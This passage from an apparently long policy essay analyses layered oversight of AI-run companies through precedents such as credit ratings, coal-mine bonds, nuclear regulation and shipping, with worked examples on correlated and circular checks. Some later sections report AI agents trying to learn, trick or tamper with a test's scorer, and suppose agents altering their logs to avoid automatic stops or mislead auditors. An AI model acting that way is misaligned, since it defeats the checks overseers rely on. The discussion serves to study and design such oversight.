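The law professor Frank Partnoy had offered an explanation nearly a decade earlier, in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999). He argued that agencies mainly sell "regulatory licences", the legal advantages that come with a high rating, such as access to buyers who may hold only investment-grade debt. An issuer will pay for that access even if the rating tells investors nothing new. An agency that provides bad information can therefore keep its customers as long as the rules require its ratings. Partnoy pointed out that agencies had prospered since the 1970s even though market prices often revealed trouble sooner than ratings did.

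The way regulators chose the agencies supports his argument. From 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decided whose ratings counted under its rules, and it mainly required that users of ratings already recognised the agency as credible. Regulators were therefore relying on investors' trust in the agencies, even though many investors used the ratings because regulators required it.

Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan tested the argument in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (2010). The Canadian agency DBRS had rated American companies for years before the SEC recognised it in 2003 and its ratings began to count under the rules. Interest rates then fell by about 0.39 percentage points for companies that DBRS rated one step higher than the other agencies did, a saving of $390,000 a year on $100 million of debt. Recognition may also have raised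 investors' opinion of DBRS, but the effect was larger near the investment-grade line, where the legal consequences are greatest.

If an authority halved the capital floor for every AI-run company with a top rating, companies would want that rating whether or not it was informative. Coal regulators similarly excused companies with an A rating from posting a real bond.

Partnoy's argument explains why issuers kept buying ratings better than it explains why these ratings failed. The same rules applied to ratings of ordinary companies, and those ratings held up much better. In the recession of 2000 to 2002, the average change to a company's rating, counting both upgrades and downgrades, was 1.8 steps down. Moody's average downgrade of securities built from loans was 4.7 steps in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008. And AIG, which lost enormous sums insuring CDOs, had used its own models to decide how much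 risk to take.

A second explanation is that the models were poor. In its final report, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes how CDO models assumed that good loans in one region would offset losses in another. For example, a slice might start to lose money when its mortgage pool has lost 5%, and be worthless once the pool has lost 8%. A CDO holding 100 such slices can absorb the losses from five bad pools. But if house prices fall across the country and every pool loses 9%, all 100 slices become worthless, and so does the CDO's AAA slice. Companies in different industries rarely fail together, which helps explain why corporate ratings held up.

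Issuers paid the agencies for ratings, which gave the agencies a reason not to look for the flaw. Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs* puts the agencies' revenue from issuers at nearly $5 billion in 2006. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares Moody's and S&P ratings from the period when the two agencies changed how they charged. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in 1974. Between those years, Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P to the same debt. The difference disappeared after S&P also began charging issuers.

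*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) found signs of the same problem in CDOs. Slices that only one agency had rated were more likely to be downgraded, which suggests that some issuers had shopped for the most favorable rating. The paper calls this evidence "suggestive", and those slices may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

The fall in American house prices, which others blame and call unforeseeable, was partly foreseen. Few people predicted that prices would drop 31% from their peak by early 2009, but in October 2006 a sister company of the Moody's rating business forecast that national prices would probably fall in 2007 and that nearly 20 cities would see a crash. By 27 February 2007, an index tracking BBB-rated mortgage securities had lost a third of its value. Moody's didn't downgrade such securities in large numbers until October, and it gave its top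 grade to 88% of the $51 billion of CDOs it rated after the first mass downgrades in July.

Many ratings therefore failed at once because the models were bad, and the agencies were slow to correct them because of the incentives that fees and rules created. Better models alone would not have removed those incentives.

### Taking ratings out of the rules

Congress tried to remove the legal advantage. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave every federal agency a year to replace the references to credit ratings in its rules with its own standard of creditworthiness. In October 2010 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the world's largest economies, published principles urging authorities to stop writing ratings into laws, and banks and investors to assess risks themselves instead of buying and selling mechanically when a rating changed.

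Removing ratings from the rules took much longer than a year. In 2012 American bank regulators redefined "investment grade" to mean that the bank itself must judge the risk of default to be low and expect full repayment on time. In 2013 they replaced ratings in the capital rule for securities built from loans. A formula now uses the share of loans in arrears and how much the pool can lose before the bank's slice is affected. The SEC removed ratings from its money market fund rules in 2015 and from the last of its rules only in 2023.

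The formula avoids the old circularity because it starts from the loans. A licensing office could similarly base an AI-run company's capital floor on how much its agents can spend and promise without a person's approval, and check those limits with the company's bank. But a formula can miss differences between two pools that have the same arrears but contain very different loans, and banks can design securities to do well under whatever formula the regulator picks.

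The Financial Stability Board's 2014 review found that countries and industries had made uneven progress in reducing their reliance on credit ratings, and that good substitutes were hard to find. Small firms often lacked the staff to assess credit risk. If 200 small pension funds each hold $1 million of a security, and a proper analysis costs $20,000, together they would spend $4 million on the same work, or 2% of what they hold. One shared rating might cost $100,000. Investors will always have that incentive to rely on ratings, whatever the law requires.

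A replacement can also be laxer than the rating it replaces. In 2009, American insurance regulators stopped using ratings to set capital for mortgage securities and hired the investment firm PIMCO to estimate the losses on each one. *Regulatory Forbearance in the US Insurance Industry* (2022), by Bo Becker, Marcus Opp and Farzad Saidi, found that the new system required capital for the losses PIMCO expected but effectively removed the extra buffer for larger losses. Insurers, especially those short of capital, became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets. All insurers also now depended on a single firm's model instead of several agencies' ratings.

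Many institutions still rely on credit ratings. American insurers use them to set capital for most corporate debt, and the international Basel standards let countries use them in bank capital rules, provided banks also do their own checks. The European Central Bank consults them when deciding which securities to accept as collateral for loans. Many private loan contracts and investment funds' rules also refer to them. During the emergency of March 2020, the Federal Reserve needed a quick way to decide which companies' debt to buy, and it mostly limited direct purchases to companies that held investment-grade ratings on 22 March.

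## How the layers in these cases depend on one another

People who run any layer are tempted to rely on somebody else's finding to save the cost of their own inspection, as banks and insurers still do when they use credit ratings. The eight cases differ in how much people relied on others' findings, and in whether anybody could stop the company when a finding was wrong.

| Case | Layers | What they rely on | Who gathers outside evidence | Who can stop the company | How it failed or might fail |
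|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware's draft law | Licence, capital floor, purpose limit | The company's application and books | Nobody has to | Secretary of State; Court of Chancery | One missed liability could distort four decisions |
| OpenAI's charitable purpose | Purpose limit, safety committee, attorneys general | Information from OpenAI | Attorneys general, mostly afterwards | The committee can halt a release; a court can order changes | The committee can't act on an attack that the company hasn't noticed |
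| Bonds for AI agents and coal mines | Register or permit, bond | Agents' logs; clean-up plans and company accounts | Mine inspectors; specialist insurers in one AI proposal | The mining authority; for AI agents, nobody yet | Self-bonds lost their backing when coal slumped; one surety backed most of a state's bonds |
| AIUC's insurance | Standard, rating, insurance | AIUC's tests | AIUC and the auditor | Nobody; insurers can only end the cover | One missed attack would make both certificate and premium wrong |
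| California's verifier laws | Register, rating, lawsuits | What verifiers report about themselves | A verifier, if the company hires one | Nobody, under these laws | A company could show its insurer only its best audit |
| Nuclear power | Licence, shared liability, property insurance, peer rating | Inspections and plant records; peer grades for the premium | The NRC, INPO and the insurers | The NRC | At Davis-Besse the NRC misread signs of corrosion and trusted the operator |
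| Merchant shipping | Flag, class certificate, insurance, port inspection | Often a single survey | Classification societies, ports, some insurers and charterers | The port | Surveyors let the *Erika* sail with a corroded hull; others forged papers |
| Financial guarantors | Ratings, guarantees, capital rules | Ratings, some based on earlier ratings | Very few; the agencies had data on the loans | A downgrade ended a guarantor's new business, but too late | Errors in mortgage ratings spread to guarantors and towns |

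The last column includes both actual and possible failures because most of the AI arrangements are new or still proposals. Coal mining, nuclear power and shipping each have officials who inspect the company and can also stop it, but none of the AI arrangements does. Delaware's Secretary of State could stop an AIC but wouldn't have to examine anything beyond its paperwork, while California's verifiers may look closely but have no power to stop anyone.

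### Supplying, replacing and weakening

One layer can supply another, replace it or weaken it. These relations are easy to confuse because a single certificate can produce all three. Suppose a verifier audits and certifies an AI-run company. The audit may supply an insurer with information for setting the premium. The certificate may replace a bond if a licensing office accepts it instead. It may also weaken the threat of a lawsuit if a court gives certified companies an easier defence.

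It is usually useful for one layer to supply information to another. Mining authorities use a mine's clean-up plan to calculate its bond, and the NRC learned things from an insurance dispute that FirstEnergy hadn't told it. This becomes a problem when the people who receive the information stop collecting any themselves, as many buyers of mortgage securities did.

Replacing one layer with another saves money and is sometimes sensible. Suppose 90 companies each pay $4,000 a year for a $200,000 bond, and a licensing office waives the bond for companies with a top rating, which all 90 have. Together they save $360,000 a year. If the verifier misjudged five of them, and each of those five has a 10% chance a year of causing a $200,000 loss that it can't pay, victims go without an average of $100,000 a year in compensation. That seems a fair trade on average, but if the verifier misjudged all five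 because of the same flaw, victims could go without the full $1 million in a single year. The companies may also grow careless once they have no bond to lose.

A bond pays out even when everybody has misjudged the company, so a regulator that accepts a rating instead has no such money to draw on when the rating is wrong. Coal regulators did this when they let companies with an A rating promise to pay for their own clean-up.

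Weakening is harder to notice because both instruments formally stay in force. An early draft of California's SB 813 would have kept victims' right to sue but made courts presume that a certified developer had been careful. Delaware's draft has a similar effect because it gives owners extra protection from claims if their AIC meets its capital floor. In the earlier example of a judgment-proof company, the threat of a lawsuit made care worth $10,000 a year, and a certificate that halved victims' chance of winning would cut that to $5,000. Liability can also weaken insurance, for example when lawyers who fear a lawsuit keep the findings about a cyberattack from insurers who could learn from them.

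### Which combinations help

*Smart Regulation* (1998), a book on environmental policy by Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky with Darren Sinclair, examines which policy instruments help one another. *Designing Smart Regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair's abridged version of the last chapter, sorts combinations by whether the instruments help one another in any setting, always interfere with one another, or do either depending on the circumstances.

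A legal minimum works well with a voluntary programme that asks for more. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme encouraged firms to cut toxic releases further than the law required. Firms that stayed out still had to meet the legal limit, so they couldn't pollute more while others cleaned up. A licence and a voluntary certificate for AI-run companies could work the same way, provided that the certificate demands more than the licence, since otherwise one of them would be redundant.

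A detailed rule on top of a pollution tax is an example of a bad pair, because the tax lets each firm find its cheapest way to pollute less and the rule takes that choice away. An insurance premium that rises with risk works similarly to the tax. Suppose a company could halve its agents' mistakes with either a $30,000 filter or $80,000 of human review. The premium would lead it to buy the filter, but a rule requiring human review would make it spend $50,000 more for the same result.

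This argument assumes that the company pays for the risk it creates, but a judgment-proof company doesn't unless insurance is compulsory. Gunningham and Sinclair themselves accept using a rule alongside a tax where pollution severely harms one place, even though the combination costs more.

They also retell a case from Mitchell's research on oil tankers that fits AI-run companies well. Governments had agreed to punish ships that deliberately discharged oil, but the penalties achieved almost nothing because hardly anyone could catch a ship doing it at sea. A later rule required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that crews no longer filled the oil tanks with seawater and pumped it out again. This rule worked despite the cost because shipbuilders, classification societies and insurers could all see whether a tanker had the tanks, none of them gained by ignoring the rule, and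 every owner needed their services. A bank that must refuse an AI agent's payments above a set limit is in a similar position to these businesses.

More layers are not necessarily better. Gunningham and Sinclair (2017), in *Smart regulation*, recommend using the smallest number of instruments that does the job, because companies can only cope with so many demands, enforcement costs public money, and some instruments clash. They call the habit of using every instrument available "smorgasbordism". The paper also recommends starting with the mildest instrument likely to work and holding stronger ones in reserve. Australia, for example, let industry phase out certain ozone-damaging chemicals voluntarily, with a law that would impose quotas automatically if industry missed its targets. The government set the trigger well short of its treaty limit, which left time to act.

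They make an exception for harm that could be catastrophic or irreversible, where a regulator should apply several instruments from the start. A company whose agents control dangerous equipment therefore needs several layers on its first day. They also doubt that mild first steps suit companies an inspector will rarely visit twice. A bookshop whose agent can't spend more than $5,000 on an order may need only a licence and a small bond, but the licence should have firm conditions because nobody may come back to check for years.

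Governments were more willing to use the phrase "smart regulation" than to follow the advice behind it. According to Gunningham and Sinclair, many of them picked a "grab bag" of tools for political reasons and were unwilling to move to tougher ones because they feared offending business. At Peach Bottom, INPO's criticism achieved little until the NRC used its power to close the plant.

### Four checks with one source in common

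This example uses invented rates to illustrate how much safety extra layers can add. Suppose four organisations each check every company, each misses 10% of the dangerous ones, and any of them can stop a company it finds dangerous. If their mistakes are unrelated, all four miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the dangerous companies, or one in 10,000.

Now suppose that a fifth of each organisation's misses come from a shared input, such as a log that the company's agent has altered. That input causes all four to miss the same 2% of dangerous companies. Each also misses another 8% through its own unrelated mistakes. The share of dangerous companies that all four miss is then 0.02 + 0.08⁴, or about one in 50.

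| Number of checks | Missed per 10,000 dangerous companies, mistakes unrelated | Missed if a fifth of misses comes from a shared input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 264 |
| 3 | 10 | 205 |
| 4 | 1 | 200 |

When the checks share an input, a second check is still worth having, but a third and fourth add very little, and a fifth would leave the number missed by all of them at 200 in 10,000. Having one of the four organisations stop using the shared input would help much more. If it still missed 10%, but for unrelated reasons, all four would miss only about 21 in 10,000.

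Nobody knows what share of misses an insurer and a licensing office have in common, and it could be far more than a fifth when both rely on the same audit. The calculation also assumes that each organisation is equally good and keeps trying, but people who know that three others are checking may do less themselves.

### A rater and an insurer that believe each other

Circular reliance can keep a mistake alive after it has happened. A second illustration shows for how long.

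If a rater estimates that a company has a 1% chance a year of causing a serious loss, but the true figure is 3%, the rater's error is two percentage points. The insurer forms its own estimate by giving weight *b* to outside evidence and the rest, 1 − *b*, to the rater's estimate. At the next review, the rater gives weight *a* to outside evidence and the rest to the insurer's estimate. If the outside evidence is correct and the company doesn't change, each round multiplies the error by (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

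| Rater's weight on outside evidence | Insurer's weight on outside evidence | Error left after one round | Rounds until less than a tenth is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | Never |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 81% | 11 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 2 |

With weights of 0.1, the rater's estimate rises from 1% to only 1.38% in the first round. If each round takes a year, the error will outlast most AI models, and probably the company. With quarterly reviews, the error would still last almost three years. The third row is more encouraging, because one party that checks properly can correct the other, even if the other never checks.

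In the first row, the rater and the insurer agree completely after one round, and both are wrong. Such agreement is therefore no reason for confidence unless somebody knows what each examined. Outside evidence doesn't help if both take it from the same faulty source, because they will then settle on the source's error. The calculation also treats the company's risk as fixed, whereas in Manso's model a rating changes the risk it measures.

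### When nobody breaks a rule

Both calculations involve somebody making a mistake, but a layered system can also go wrong while everyone in it follows the rules. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, who all work for the bank Santander, simulated a lender with 200 automated components that approve or refuse loans.

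The simulated applicants came in two groups with the same true ability to repay, but members of one group had short credit histories, which made estimates of their creditworthiness less certain. Each component lowered applicants' scores for uncertainty. For example, if two people have an estimated score of 0.50 and a component subtracts 0.3 times the uncertainty, the person with an uncertainty of 0.30 ends up with 0.41 and the person with an uncertainty of 0.65 ends up with about 0.31. If the pass mark is 0.40, only the first gets a loan.

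The control on each component required it to treat applicants with the same final score alike, and every component always did. But they all responded to the same signal about losses on the loan portfolio by penalizing uncertainty more heavily, and the gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 percentage points to 41, eight times the researchers' limit. When the simulation also monitored the overall gap and restricted the components that contributed most to it, the gap stayed at 5.2 points.

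The simulated monitor could detect the gap perfectly and act at once, which a real bank couldn't. The researchers claim only to have shown that such a failure is possible. An AI-run company could fail in a similar way. For example, one agent might be allowed to approve new suppliers, another to order up to $5,000 at a time, and a third to pay every invoice that matches an order. An auditor who tested each agent separately would pass all three, but together they could send all the company's cash to a supplier that doesn't exist. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues recommend keeping a map of the models, data, tools and permissions that a company's agents share. A licensing office could keep a similar map of what its insurers and verifiers share.

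### What changes when AI does the checking

The company, its verifier and its insurer may all use the same AI model, and so overlook the same faults. The evidence suggests that using models from different developers helps less than one would hope.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against a third of the time if they had guessed. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. When one model marked another's answers, it tended to overrate models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted errors it would also have made.

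*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 events. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together exactly. The paper suggests that overlapping training data and similar training methods may be responsible.

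The models in those comparisons are old, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had AI systems mark essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies that people had already marked. They compared Jev, a cheap classifier that returns only probabilities, with language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which write out an explanation. When Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their mistakes had been independent. Passing Jev's low-confidence cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single system.

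"Wrong" here means different from the human markers, who may have followed unwritten conventions. Marking essays is also very different from auditing companies. Even so, a second AI opinion can't count as a separate check until somebody has measured how often it repeats the first one's mistakes. If a verifier's model and an insurer's model each miss 10% of dangerous companies, and the insurer's model repeats half of the verifier's misses, both miss 5%, five times as many as if their mistakes were unrelated. A person who phones the landlord to ask whether the rent has arrived would probably add more than a third model.

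AI agents may also try to influence how others score them. In the Hugging Face incident, agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of Greenblatt's August report with two METR researchers. A human manager can cheat an auditor too, but an agent can try many more ways to cheat and may find one even if nobody asked it to.

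The other change is speed, because an agent that makes 200 decisions a day makes 73,000 between annual inspections. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, argue that periodic reviews can't keep up with AI in finance. They propose small control programs that run beside each model and act within milliseconds, further controls run by the firm, regulators' agents that watch the whole sector, and independent auditors. They want these to be varied and decentralised so that someone who takes over a few can't disable the rest. Fast controls are necessary, but the fastest ones in this design belong to the firm, so a regulator would need to test them from outside.

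### Design rules and what they cost

The people running each layer should gather at least some evidence of their own. A licensing office could get statements directly from the company's bank, the insurer could test the agents, and whoever holds the bond could collect customers' complaints. Making just one check independent of the shared input brings most of the benefit, so four full inspections aren't necessary. However, the company has to answer questions from more people, and each of them needs somebody who understands the answers.

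The licensing office, insurer and verifier also need a defined order of reliance, so that none of them counts as evidence a finding based on its own. The licensing office may rely partly on the insurer, and the insurer partly on the verifier, but the insurer may not treat the licence as a sign of safety. Working in this order causes delay. If the verifier takes six weeks, the insurer three and the office four, the company waits 13 weeks, whereas Delaware's Committee normally has to decide in 30 days. Circular reliance can also return at renewal, when last year's licence looks like a good reason to renew this year's policy.

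Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, set out such an order for robots. First, someone tests whether the AI model respects physical safety limits. Those results shape an independent examination of the whole robot, which in turn limits what a site's operator may allow. Each permission covers one robot, one kind of task and one site, so a robot can pass the first two stages and still have no permission to serve meals in a given care home. Without the last stage, people would easily mistake a certificate of what the robot can do for permission to do it.

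The order is sensible, but the numbers need work. Before a robot may work with less supervision, it must complete at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in 400 hours. If interventions occur at random, a robot that needs intervention three times as often would still pass a 400-hour trial about one time in five. Eide and Holt call their thresholds informed proposals that nobody has yet validated. Their paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and their company, Wybe Labs, wrote two of the three layers.

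Random inspection makes cheating riskier, because neither the owner nor the agent can prepare for a particular day or choose which agent the inspector sees. But inspections have to be frequent enough to deter cheating. Suppose a shop saves $10,000 a year by leaving out a safeguard and would lose all $60,000 it has if an inspector found out. At a 5% chance of inspection, its expected loss is only $3,000, so it still gains by cheating. The chance would have to exceed one in six to deter it. Inspecting 1,000 such shops at that rate, at $10,000 an inspection, would cost about $1.7 million a year, or $1,700 per shop. Inspecting riskier companies more often, as ports do with ships, would reduce the cost.

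Somebody must also be able to stop the company without another layer's consent. Suppose four organisations each recognise 90% of dangerous companies, and their mistakes are unrelated. If all four must agree before anyone acts, about 34% of dangerous companies keep trading. If any one of them can act alone, only one in 10,000 does. But if each also wrongly stops 2% of sound companies a year, nearly 8% of sound companies will have to close at some point in the year.

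A reasonable compromise is to give the power to one or two bodies and let them stop new contracts and large payments for a few days, subject to a quick appeal to somebody else. Some of these stops can be automatic. In Eide and Holt's design, a robot that no longer meets its conditions automatically loses its permission and drops to a lower level of autonomy. Its permission is also suspended automatically after a minor injury or a near miss. An automatic stop is fast and immune to lobbying, but it can respond only to what the records contain, so an agent could prevent the stop by altering its logs.

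The remaining rule is to plan for the loss of one layer. Insurers may exclude AI agents, a guarantor may lose its rating, or the only qualified verifier may close. As Alpha's bankruptcy showed, a company may not find a replacement in time. A warning level well above the minimum would help. If the capital floor is $250,000 and the licensing office steps in at $400,000, a company losing $30,000 a month has five months to find money or close in an orderly way. The drawback is that $150,000 sits idle in a company that may never need it.

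The plan should also distinguish between one company losing its insurance and all insurers leaving the market. A single uninsured company can stop taking new business until it finds another policy. But if every insurer withdraws in the same week, a rule that closes uninsured companies would close every company at once, including the careful ones. The office could let companies with a clean inspection continue for 90 days under tighter spending limits, backed by a bond that stays in place until new cover starts.

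### The expense of checking twice

One objection is that duplicate checking is expensive and favours large companies. Three $10,000 inspections a year would take 7.5% of the revenue of a shop with $400,000 in annual sales, but less than 0.01% of the revenue of a company with $400 million. Large companies also have full-time staff to deal with inspectors. Strict rules could therefore protect them from small AI-run competitors that might have offered lower prices.

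Much of the duplication is avoidable. Everyone can safely use one register to find out who owns a company, because anybody can check this. Judgements about how the agents behave need a second look, but checking a sample is often enough. If a verifier inspects every company, the insurer repeats a tenth of the inspections and the licensing office a twentieth, the average cost is $11,500 per company, instead of $30,000 if all three inspect every company. The sample won't catch every mistake, but a verifier who doesn't know which work others will repeat has a reason to do all of it properly. Small companies can also accept a narrow purpose and a low spending limit, which leaves less to inspect.

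This reply doesn't remove the advantage of size, since $11,500 is still nearly 3% of the small shop's revenue. A government could base fees on the harm a company could cause instead of charging a flat fee, and pay part of the cost for the smallest companies. But it shouldn't excuse a company from checks just because it is small. If a judgment-proof company can't afford the checks its risks require, and nobody will back it, its prices are low partly because other people bear its risks.
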